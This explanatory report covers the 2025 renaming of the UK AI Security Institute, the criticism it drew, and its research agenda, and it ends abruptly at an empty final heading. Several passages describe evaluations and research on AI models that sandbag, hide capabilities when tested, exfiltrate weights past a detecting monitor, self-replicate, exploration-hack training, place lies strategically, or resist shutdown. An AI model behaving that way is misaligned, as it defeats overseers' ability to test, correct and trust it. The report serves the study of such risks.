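# How outsiders judged the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 renaming and research agenda

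## What changed at the institute in February and May 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and look for ways to make them safer. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the government renamed it, gave it a new team on crime and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On 6 May AISI published a research agenda.

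The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In February and May 2025, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government broke up that department in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

### Origin and first remit

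Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April with an initial £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), justified a state body by saying that AI companies ran most safety tests themselves, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that some tests required secret knowledge about weapons and national security, which only governments hold. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

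AISI was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It would need companies' consent to access their models.

DSIT named four areas for early evaluations. One was misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. Another was loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a course of action that its human overseers cannot stop or correct. Evaluators would look for abilities that might lead to this, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself. A third was how easily attackers can get round the safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

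The remaining area, "societal impacts", matters most for the later dispute. DSIT said it covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, damage to democracy and to trust in institutions, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. Part of this is usually called algorithmic bias, which means that an AI system gives systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. In the research plans, DSIT also suggested that AISI might build techniques to check training data for bias. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that Sunak had made these social questions part of AISI's task, and that AISI had invited grant applications on them. On paper, the remit therefore ranged from bias and disinformation to humanity losing control of advanced systems.

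It is harder to establish how much work AISI did at the social end of that range. Looking back on its first year, the AI Security Institute listed the targets of its evaluations as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". Social effects came last, and the list did not name bias.

The founding document also defined "AI safety", the term in AISI's original name, and "AI security", the term that later replaced it, and DSIT put both in scope. AI safety meant understanding and preventing harms of every kind from AI, deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic harms. The definition of AI security was much narrower and covered only protecting AI systems themselves against attack, theft and leaks.

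### The announcement of 14 February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

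"Security" here meant protecting the country and its citizens from hostile states, terrorists and criminals who use AI. In 2023 DSIT had used "AI security" more narrowly, to mean the protection of AI systems. In the founding document's terms, nearly everything covered by the new meaning counts as AI safety. So the new name still referred to harms that AI causes, but only to some of them.

The organisational changes included a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crime and security, including ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cyber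 security. Some of this built on older plans, since DSIT had written in 2023 that AISI would use the expertise of the defence and national security community.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. A different unit, Sovereign AI, arranged the agreement, which dealt mainly with using AI in public services and scientific research. The Stack quoted the memorandum of understanding, in which the two sides committed to fostering "the continued responsible development and deployment of AI". Meyer added that the deal was not exclusive and that neither side had mentioned money. The agreement had little to do with AISI, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with AISI on evaluating models.

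The UK government wrote in the release that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, and this sentence drew most of the later comment. Later in the release, Kyle said that the work of AISI "won't change". Both statements can be true only if AISI had not been working on bias, or had done too little for stopping to make a difference.

Kyle described the exclusion differently in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that AISI's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and that they were scientists, not politicians. But the 2023 plan had never included that decision or freedom of speech among their tasks. Their task was to measure biased outputs, which is technical work, although anyone who does it must first choose a standard of fairness.

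Loss of control remained on AISI's agenda. Kyle told the conference that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quoted AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that AISI still took seriously the problem of keeping oversight of systems with general, human-like abilities.

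Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public. He promised that testing would not be a barrier to market access or a "blocker to innovation". Around the same time, he said in a Times interview quoted by Transformer that the government intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that in November 2026 AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

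### Kyle's two accounts to Parliament

On 24 February Kyle explained the decision to Parliament twice, in slightly different terms. His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), presents the new name as a better description of what the institute already did. He wrote that the name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

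Kyle sent a letter (2025) the same day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations", and did not claim that the priorities had stayed the same. He used the future tense for the exclusion, as the press release had: AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

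Weapons and cyberattacks had been priorities since 2023, but the founding document also listed biased outputs and discrimination, so it does not support the word "always". AISI's account of its first year is consistent with the weaker claim that bias had never been central to its work. Kyle's texts do not mention any project on bias that AISI would now end.

In both the statement and the letter, Kyle pointed to two programmes elsewhere in DSIT that would deal with bias instead. Meyer had asked the government who would do so at the time of the announcement, but received no reply before publication. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of "socio-technical" remedies for bias and discrimination, which address the social setting as well as the software. The department's work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Kyle gave neither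 programme the task that DSIT had sketched for AISI in 2023, which was to test the most advanced models for biased outputs.

### The edits to the website

AISI also changed its website. Politico compared the old and new wording, and Transformer quoted its findings. In its reasons for evaluating models, AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", and "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". It removed references to the risk that AI might create "unequal outcomes" or harm "individual welfare". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) mentions the edits too, but it cites Politico, so the evidence for them comes from one newsroom's comparison.

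These edits do not fit easily with the assurance that the work would not change. An impact is something AI does to people, which an evaluator can look for in a model, while resilience is a society's ability to cope. The agenda that followed in May gave "societal resilience" a specific meaning, though on the web page alone the difference might be only one of tone.

### The research agenda of 6 May 2025

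In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI still used the word "safety", describing its staff as the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research". It said it chooses topics by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes that risk worse, and whether a government body is well placed to work on solutions.

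The agenda has six risk domains: Cyber Misuse, Dual-use Science, Criminal Misuse, Autonomous Systems, Societal Resilience and Human Influence. Two further teams work on methods of measurement across all of them, and three work on solutions. Set against the evaluation priorities of 2023, the programme looks like this:

| Evaluation priority, November 2023 | Place in the agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|
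| Misuse, including cybercrime, biology and chemistry | Cyber Misuse, Dual-use Science, Criminal Misuse |
| Safeguards and their weaknesses | Safeguard Analysis (solutions) |
| Loss of control | Autonomous Systems; Control and Alignment (solutions) |
| Manipulation, persuasion, psychological effects | Human Influence |
| Effects on democracy and trust in institutions | Partly in Human Influence and Societal Resilience |
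| Privacy harms | No domain of their own |
| Biased outputs, systemic discrimination | None |

AISI gave no reason in the agenda for the empty last row. The closest the agenda comes to covering differences between groups is a plan to find out whether an AI system can deceive some kinds of people more easily than others.

**Misuse.** AISI had built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks. Such tests tend to miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also probed models by hand. AISI planned studies in which people with little skill attempt hacking tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, to measure how much the model helps. The criminal misuse team had assembled requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and put them to a range of models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial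 help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI conceded that these tests covered only text and single exchanges, and measured willingness to help rather than the harm that might follow.

The **autonomous systems** team borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation to map how control over an AI system could fail. It breaks each dangerous ability down into smaller ones and writes a test for each. A set of 50 tasks measures whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system must smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The team was especially concerned about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. A model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, wait to misbehave until a date when testing should be over, or underperform because it has detected that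 it is being tested.

The Human Influence team studies deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. In one experiment, a player acting as detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. Either player can be an AI system. AISI described Societal Resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". Its staff were to track how businesses and individuals use AI and to watch for large-scale dangers: overreliance, markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, job losses that threaten the economy, and failures in critical infrastructure. The 2023 plan for societal impacts had also included usage data, but it had called for testing models' outputs for bias as well.

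Much of the institute's work on solutions uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing a rough one shows researchers where evidence is missing. The Safeguard Analysis team attacks the protections on models to improve them. Using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the team found that leading models often complied with malicious requests even when nobody had tried to trick them. A separate workstream, Control, prepares for AI systems whose goals do not match what people intend.

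Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. AISI's alignment team chose to begin with honesty, reasoning that a deceptive system could hide whatever its overseers most need to know. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if training has converged (settled into a stable end state), the system has a certain property, such as honesty. These proofs do not show that training does converge, and the team wants experiments and further theory to establish that.

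Its first planned safety case rests on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge questions too complex to check directly. AISI listed several obstacles. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Human judges make systematic errors. A model may never try the behaviour that training is meant to reward, and then training does not converge as the proof requires. Continued training after release can keep a system honest only on average, but in some settings a single dishonest answer could be disastrous.

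AISI warned that the agenda was incomplete. Its lists of future projects were samples, and AISI said the work was too sensitive for it to publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It defined Dual-use Science, which concerns AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, in one sentence and noted that the document would not cover it. Outside readers had the least information about the programme's work on chemical and biological weapons, which had been the government's first example of a security risk in February.

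## February 2025: reactions to the new name

### The Paris summit

The new name came three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, and many commentators judged the two events together. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported. Meyer noted that Vance had come to talk about "AI opportunity". Dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing declaration, but the United States and the UK refused. According to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the declaration committed its signatories to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI.

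The British government explained its refusal by saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The British refusal was more surprising than the American one, which Meyer thought predictable because the Trump administration opposed diversity and inclusion programmes and the declaration referred to inclusive AI.

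Before his speech in Munich, Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", which was close to Vance's message. But neither Axios nor Meyer reported that the US government had asked for the new name, so the case for American influence rests on timing and tone.

### Bias and other everyday harms

The most detailed objection came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI and data affect society. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted his statement at length. Birtwistle accepted that national security is an essential duty of government, and he called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he said the government still needed to understand what AI does to inequality, jobs and the environment, and he was "deeply concerned" that it had explicitly cut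 bias from AISI's scope. Ministers had earlier promised to tackle such harms through AISI, and he could not tell whether they still planned to tackle them elsewhere.

Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He said the report's main conclusions included the finding that AI can make existing prejudice worse, both social and political, and lead to discrimination. Ministers could not easily dismiss the report, because the UK had commissioned it and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had planned for AISI to house the report's secretariat.

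Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The Independent did not name the scandals, but the Australian one is almost certainly Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) explains that the scheme compared fortnightly benefit payments with annual income from tax records, and spread the annual figure evenly across the year. For example, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and live on benefits. The algorithm would divide the year's income of A$26,000 by 26, assume that the worker had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and demand money back. People needed payslips from the period to contest the debt. The Federal Court declared such debt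 notices invalid in 2019, and the failures cost A$565 million.

Birtwistle identified the Dutch case when he gave evidence to Parliament in October 2025, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. It made thousands of mistakes, and some wrongly accused families faced financial ruin, according to Public Law Project's *PLP Briefing House of Commons AI Debate* (2023). The British scandal is harder to identify. He may have meant the algorithm that set school exam grades in 2020, which caused a public outcry, or a visa algorithm that the government dropped the same year. The visa algorithm sorted applicants by nationality, and its feedback loops reinforced existing biases, according to SafeGround's *AI Bias in Australia*.

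Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch system was a frontier model. Robodebt used no machine learning. The Dutch authorities were already using their system in 2013, and it relied on statistical correlations between families' characteristics, according to Rights for Children's *Public sector 'AI' fail*. DSIT had told AISI to concentrate on the most advanced AI, so even under its old name AISI would probably not have tested either system. Although the scandals are good evidence that biased automation can ruin lives, they do little to show that the renaming removed a protection against it.

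AISI's own early work supports Birtwistle better. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies of bias in an account of its methods. In one, researchers repeated an earlier experiment on image generators with newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew mostly people who were not white.

The other study tested career advice from language models. Researchers invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, a model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model recommended becoming a historian 74% of the time. AISI gave these figures as an example,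 not as the average effect. The study shows that AISI had found a way to measure bias in general-purpose models where it could affect someone's earnings.

After that, AISI's published work covered bias less and less. AISI said it would build on these studies but focus particularly on psychological effects and what people come to believe. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and safeguards, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The same month, AISI said its tests had "an emphasis on national security-related risks", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

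In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave the priorities under "societal impacts" as manipulation and whether AI advice is safe and beneficial. The team responsible had also begun to study criminal misuse. Meyer found that AISI had invited grant applications on bias in AI for transport and emergency services, but its own researchers had mostly stopped studying bias before Kyle spoke, which is why he could say that their work would not change.

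Ten days later, Kyle answered Birtwistle's question about a plan by naming two DSIT programmes, but neither had the task of testing frontier models for bias. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, was not an obvious substitute either. DSIT had named it in 2023 as a body whose work AISI's social evaluations would build on, but Kyle told the institute to change direction later in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*.

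That October, Birtwistle again described a gap in regulation, telling the parliamentary committee that no regulator covered AI in recruitment or in benefits and tax administration. He added that any business could now buy software to scan CVs, often built on a large language model. CV scanning is a stronger example than Robodebt because a bias in one general-purpose model could spread to thousands of employers, and a test like AISI's career study might detect it.

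Both sides said the public agreed with them, but neither gave a survey figure. Birtwistle called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". A government spokesperson, quoted in SC UK's *More Than a Name*, said the change put AISI "precisely where the British public expects it to be".

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, was more concerned with who makes decisions about AI models. He had already criticised the UK's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration, and he called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He argued that if the government stopped considering what data companies use to train models, it would leave that decision to the most powerful internet platforms. But AISI had never had a say in that decision, and at most might have built tools for checking the data.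 The public therefore lost a possible source of information about training data, a smaller loss than Dudfield implied.

### Defence and independence

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at AI Now, a US research institute that studies the social effects of AI. Her statement (AI Now Institute, 2025) concerns the use of frontier models by armed forces and security services, and does not mention bias.

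Khlaaf took AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to this use, just as large AI companies were announcing national security work of their own. She argued that the models could themselves endanger national security, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the prospect that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She considered evaluation adequate only if it was independent, "insulated from industry partnerships" and held to the standard that engineers apply to safety-critical systems.

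Khlaaf read more into the defence partnership than the government had announced. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the laboratory's scientists worked with AISI to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning scientific abilities that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Such research into what an enemy or terrorist could do with a model does not amount to approving it for British forces. AISI did not certify systems, so it could not formally approve a model, although a ministry eager to buy one might treat a reassuring test report as approval.

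Her point about independence is harder to answer. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* noted that the government's agreement with Anthropic came only a few months after AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and a different unit had negotiated it. But the department whose staff tested Anthropic's products now also hoped to use them.

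Kyle told Parliament that AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading developers, and he did not treat this closeness as a problem. AISI took a similar view in *Early lessons*, which listed freedom from conflicts of interest among the benefits of outside testing but also called the tester a "constructive partner" to developers. A body that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. This difficulty predated the new name, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had questioned voluntary testing in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly.

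### A retreat from catastrophic risk, or a return to it

Some readers of the announcement feared that AISI was also giving up on the largest dangers. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to focus on the potential for "AI running amok". Shakeel Hashim thought the opposite, and called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks" in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Hashim argued that by separating bias and ethics from AI safety and calling what remained "security", the UK could keep working on catastrophic risks with less partisan opposition. When Sunak founded AISI in 2023, Hashim wrote, there was "overwhelming pressure" to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety. Combining them made safety harder to advance, in his view, because US Republicans would reject the whole package over the one part they disliked. He considered bias very important but "politically intractable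 in the near future".

Hashim told readers to see the rebranding primarily as an attempt "to suck up to Trump". Kyle did have something to gain from American goodwill, as he had just told The Times that he was confident Trump would not oppose compulsory testing. American politics may explain why ministers announced the exclusion of bias so prominently in February, but not why AISI had already left it off its list of priorities in October 2024, before Trump won the election. Hashim acknowledged that the difficulty of combining ethics and safety "predates Trump".

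The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, made the opposing case in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The group distinguished between the English words "safety" and "security", which many languages do not separate. Chinese, for example, uses *ānquán* for both. Safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty equipment, as in aviation safety. Security usually implies an adversary, as in airport security.

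The group concluded from the government's examples that AISI would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator". It was willing to debate the merits of work on bias, but was alarmed by the apparent neglect of AI systems that fail without anyone attacking them. It compared studying misuse alone to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe "and only worrying about who the pilot is". It wrote that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people would soon hand them more decisions. It warned that a malfunction in a water system, an electricity grid, a financial market or a battle could be devastating.

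This was a fair reading of the press release, in which every example involved a criminal or a hostile state, but other official remarks contradict that reading. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, began his assurance that the institute still took the control of human-like AI seriously with the words "it's not just bad actors". On 24 February Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that AISI would be critical to understanding them. He cited the International AI Safety Report in support, which Birtwistle had also used to defend work on bias.

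Hogarth and Kyle answered the fear that AISI would ignore AI systems that slip out of control. They said less about ordinary unreliability, where a model causes harm without deceiving anyone or escaping control, for example by misreading a sensor and shutting down a power station. Kyle did mention the use of AI in critical infrastructure, but only while discussing what might happen without "the checks and balances of people directing them". The aeroplane comparison applies most directly to mechanical failure, and the Center for AI Policy received no clear answer on that point.

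### What the word "security" covered

The government excluded bias from the renamed institute's remit but kept loss of control. A biased system might decide who should repay welfare benefits and wrongly accuse people with irregular incomes. Loss of control might involve a highly capable AI agent that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to switch it off. Under the ordinary distinction between safety and security, both are safety problems, because no criminal or foreign power directs the harm.

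The government therefore cannot have used the presence of an attacker to decide which risks were "security" risks. It may have used severity instead, since it said that AISI would concentrate on "the most serious risks". A runaway AI might do far more damage than a benefits system, although nobody yet knows how likely that is. Robodebt did cause damage, across a whole country. The government's choice makes sense if seriousness depends on the worst that could happen, but is much harder to defend if proven harm counts for more.

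"Security" could be read more generously as protection against anything that actively resists control, whether human or machine. The escaped AI would then count as an adversary, because evaluators who test for deception have to assume that the system may work against them. This definition would exclude the faulty power station and the benefits algorithm, which can be unjust but does not try to evade its auditors. Kyle did not define the word this way, or in any other way that would separate the escaped AI from the benefits algorithm.

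Without a definition of "security", the name was a poor guide to what AISI would study. Hashim's political account explains the choice better than the word's meaning does, because in February 2025 bias was a partisan subject in Washington, and a minister could warn about runaway AI in the language of national defence.

### Those who thought the name mattered little

Brad Carson, president of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared more about AISI's work than its name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He argued that a country cannot be secure while its AI is unsafe, and that neglecting national security makes people less safe. His test was whether AISI continued to make AI "safe, secure and beneficial", which it was too early to judge when the new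 name was announced.

Companies that sell security products had more reason to like the word "security". Suzanne Button, a technology executive at the software company Elastic, told SC UK that the government was taking a pragmatic approach to "tangible, immediate risks". She added that safety and security must work together, and that the effect would depend on practical safeguards and clear regulation.

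The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, wanted a different institute altogether. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), by the think tank's head of UK and EU digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" to collect and spread good practice in using AI. Bhatti argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on faster adoption, and that a body devoted to narrow risks would matter less and less under either name. Bhatti, who had no stake in defending AISI's record on bias, agreed with Hogarth that its main focus had always been extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

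Britain already had people working on AI adoption, including the Sovereign AI unit. Bhatti's proposal would have given that job to the staff who test the companies' models, which would have considerably worsened the conflict of interest that worried Khlaaf.

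## May 2025 onwards: how the research agenda was judged

The research agenda drew much less comment than the new name, and most of it was summary. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, sorts the contents into three priorities without criticising any of them. Whittaker's *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, does much the same. The trade publication UKAuthority lists the research areas and quotes Kyle.

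Civil society groups appear to have published nothing about the agenda itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection in The Independent and AI Now's statement both date from February. The government had announced three months before the agenda that bias would be left out, so its absence can hardly have surprised either group. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they approved.

The detailed discussion came from alignment researchers, who were mostly responding to a longer account that AISI's Alignment Team wrote of its own plans. The team posted it a day after the agenda appeared, on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field publish.

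### Dividing the problem among specialists

UK AISI's Alignment Team started from the premise that nobody knows of a technical safeguard that would stay reliable once AI passes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which it can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team thought poor coordination was one thing holding researchers back. The parts of the problem depend on one another in ways that are hard to see, so researchers tend to choose questions that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter as much.

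The team's remedy was to write safety cases for methods that do not work yet. It would take a proposal for aligning AI, set out the whole argument a developer would need to make, and mark where evidence was missing. It would then restate each gap as a problem in an established field, such as game theory or complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires), and pay specialists in that field to work on it. A member of the team had presented the same approach two weeks earlier in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025).

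One such gap is the search for "bad contexts", inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks could work on this without decoding a whole network, while others could assume a solution exists and work on the rest of the argument. The team believed the problems already on its list could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

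The team started with honesty partly because an honest system would be useful in itself. People could ask the system whether a proposed action might cause harm, or let it do further alignment research without fearing sabotage. The team also thought honesty was easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment.

### How debate is meant to work

The team chose debate for its first full sketch. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time of the sketch, had proposed the method with colleagues in 2018. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from the problem that people may be unable to judge whether a superhuman system is behaving well, even when the system explains itself. Suppose a model writes a program too long for anyone to check and says it is secure, and a second model argues that it is not. The critic can point to a single line and the defender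 can reply, narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle it without reading the whole program. Training then rewards the winner, so both models should learn to be honest if the truth is easier to defend than a lie.

The team listed four claims that a developer would have to establish before trusting a system trained in this way:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
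2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the models play it well.
3. The models will behave in much the same way after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each claim has a known weakness. A model could undermine the first through "exploration hacking", avoiding the behaviour that training is meant to find and reward. The third could fail because users ask things that never came up in training, and continued training after release only partly fixes this.

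The second claim faces a problem that theorists call obfuscated arguments, which emerged from an experiment on people that Irving described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, asked people to debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, but one survived. A dishonest debater could make a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake, without either debater knowing where it was. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

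A cleverer judge would not solve this, because the honest side has no counterargument to give. Irving said that the same problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems, and that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". In 2025 the team was working on a variant called prover-estimator debate. One model breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it does not have to find the exact error. The team warned that this might work only for arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

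The fourth claim is that the team's "asymptotic guarantees" are proofs that hold only if training has enough time, good human data and a large enough network. The team regarded this approach as a middle course between experiments on today's models, which may reveal too little about much stronger ones, and a complete mathematical proof of safety, which may be out of reach.

The proofs would usually allow a small error rate, ε (epsilon), so the system would be right with probability 1 − ε. If ε is one in a million, a model that gives a billion answers will get about a thousand wrong. Standard learning theory treats those errors as scattered at random, in which case most might do little damage. But a deceptive model could concentrate its errors in the cases where a lie would help it most, which would make the guarantee nearly useless even though the error rate was the same.

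The UK AISI team acknowledged that existing theory predicts debate will not settle into approximate honesty while the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. It also pointed out that debate rewards correctness, which differs from honesty because an honest system can be mistaken.

### A sceptic's reply

The most substantial comment under the post came from a reader who did not expect debate to "pan out" but was glad of the plan. The commenter wrote that working on debate still led the team to smaller problems that would be "broadly useful". Other researchers might also have found useful problems by starting from human feedback or a different kind of machine learning.

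The commenter sorted the team's problems into theorems about particular forms of debate and attempts to precisely define vague ideas much smaller than alignment as a whole. The commenter suggested that a third group was missing, for problems involving ideas too large to define before using them. Researchers would need to find out how an AI system could safely build up these ideas or learn them indirectly. The commenter gave the example of "systematic human error", which was on the team's own list, and asked "what error isn't systematic?" in a detailed enough model of a person.

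A member of the team replied, accepting the grouping and agreeing that some results should be useful without debate. They had come to think that exploration hacking might be a larger share of the alignment problem than it had seemed, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. To deal with human error, they suggested assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions. Researchers would then design the debate to check whether errors in that fraction could reverse the answer, and to report uncertainty if so.

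This is a sensible way to handle human error, and it requires less faith in human judges than assuming their mistakes are random. But it works by narrowing a broad idea until someone can define it, which puts it in the commenter's second group. The reply left out how a system might acquire a concept nobody can write down, so it did not answer the objection. One exchange cannot show what the whole field thought, but it shows why someone could reject debate and still support the agenda.

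### Paying for the missing pieces

In July 2025, AISI began funding outsiders to work on the gaps through the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million. Companies, charities and other governments contributed. AISI wrote in the launch post that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". It listed them roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical, and conceded that debate took up a lot of space because its own teams knew that area best.

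Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the £15 million fund (about $20 million) a meaningful addition, since Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But the fund was much smaller than the £59 million that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, was already spending on a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

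By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and selected 60 projects. Two of the three projects it described fit the plan to recruit specialists from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study incentives and information, and part of their project is about what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the model easier to predict.

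The third grant went to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Bengio was on the fund's advisory board when it launched, though AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed the proposals.

Some of the trade press was less impressed by the growth. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asked whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discussed the American companies' contributions alongside questions about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology.

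AISI said in February that applications for a second round would open that summer, but they did not. By August, AISI had posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing to apply had no second round to apply to, and AISI's plan to draw new people into the field needed steady funding.

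### Irving's view from inside

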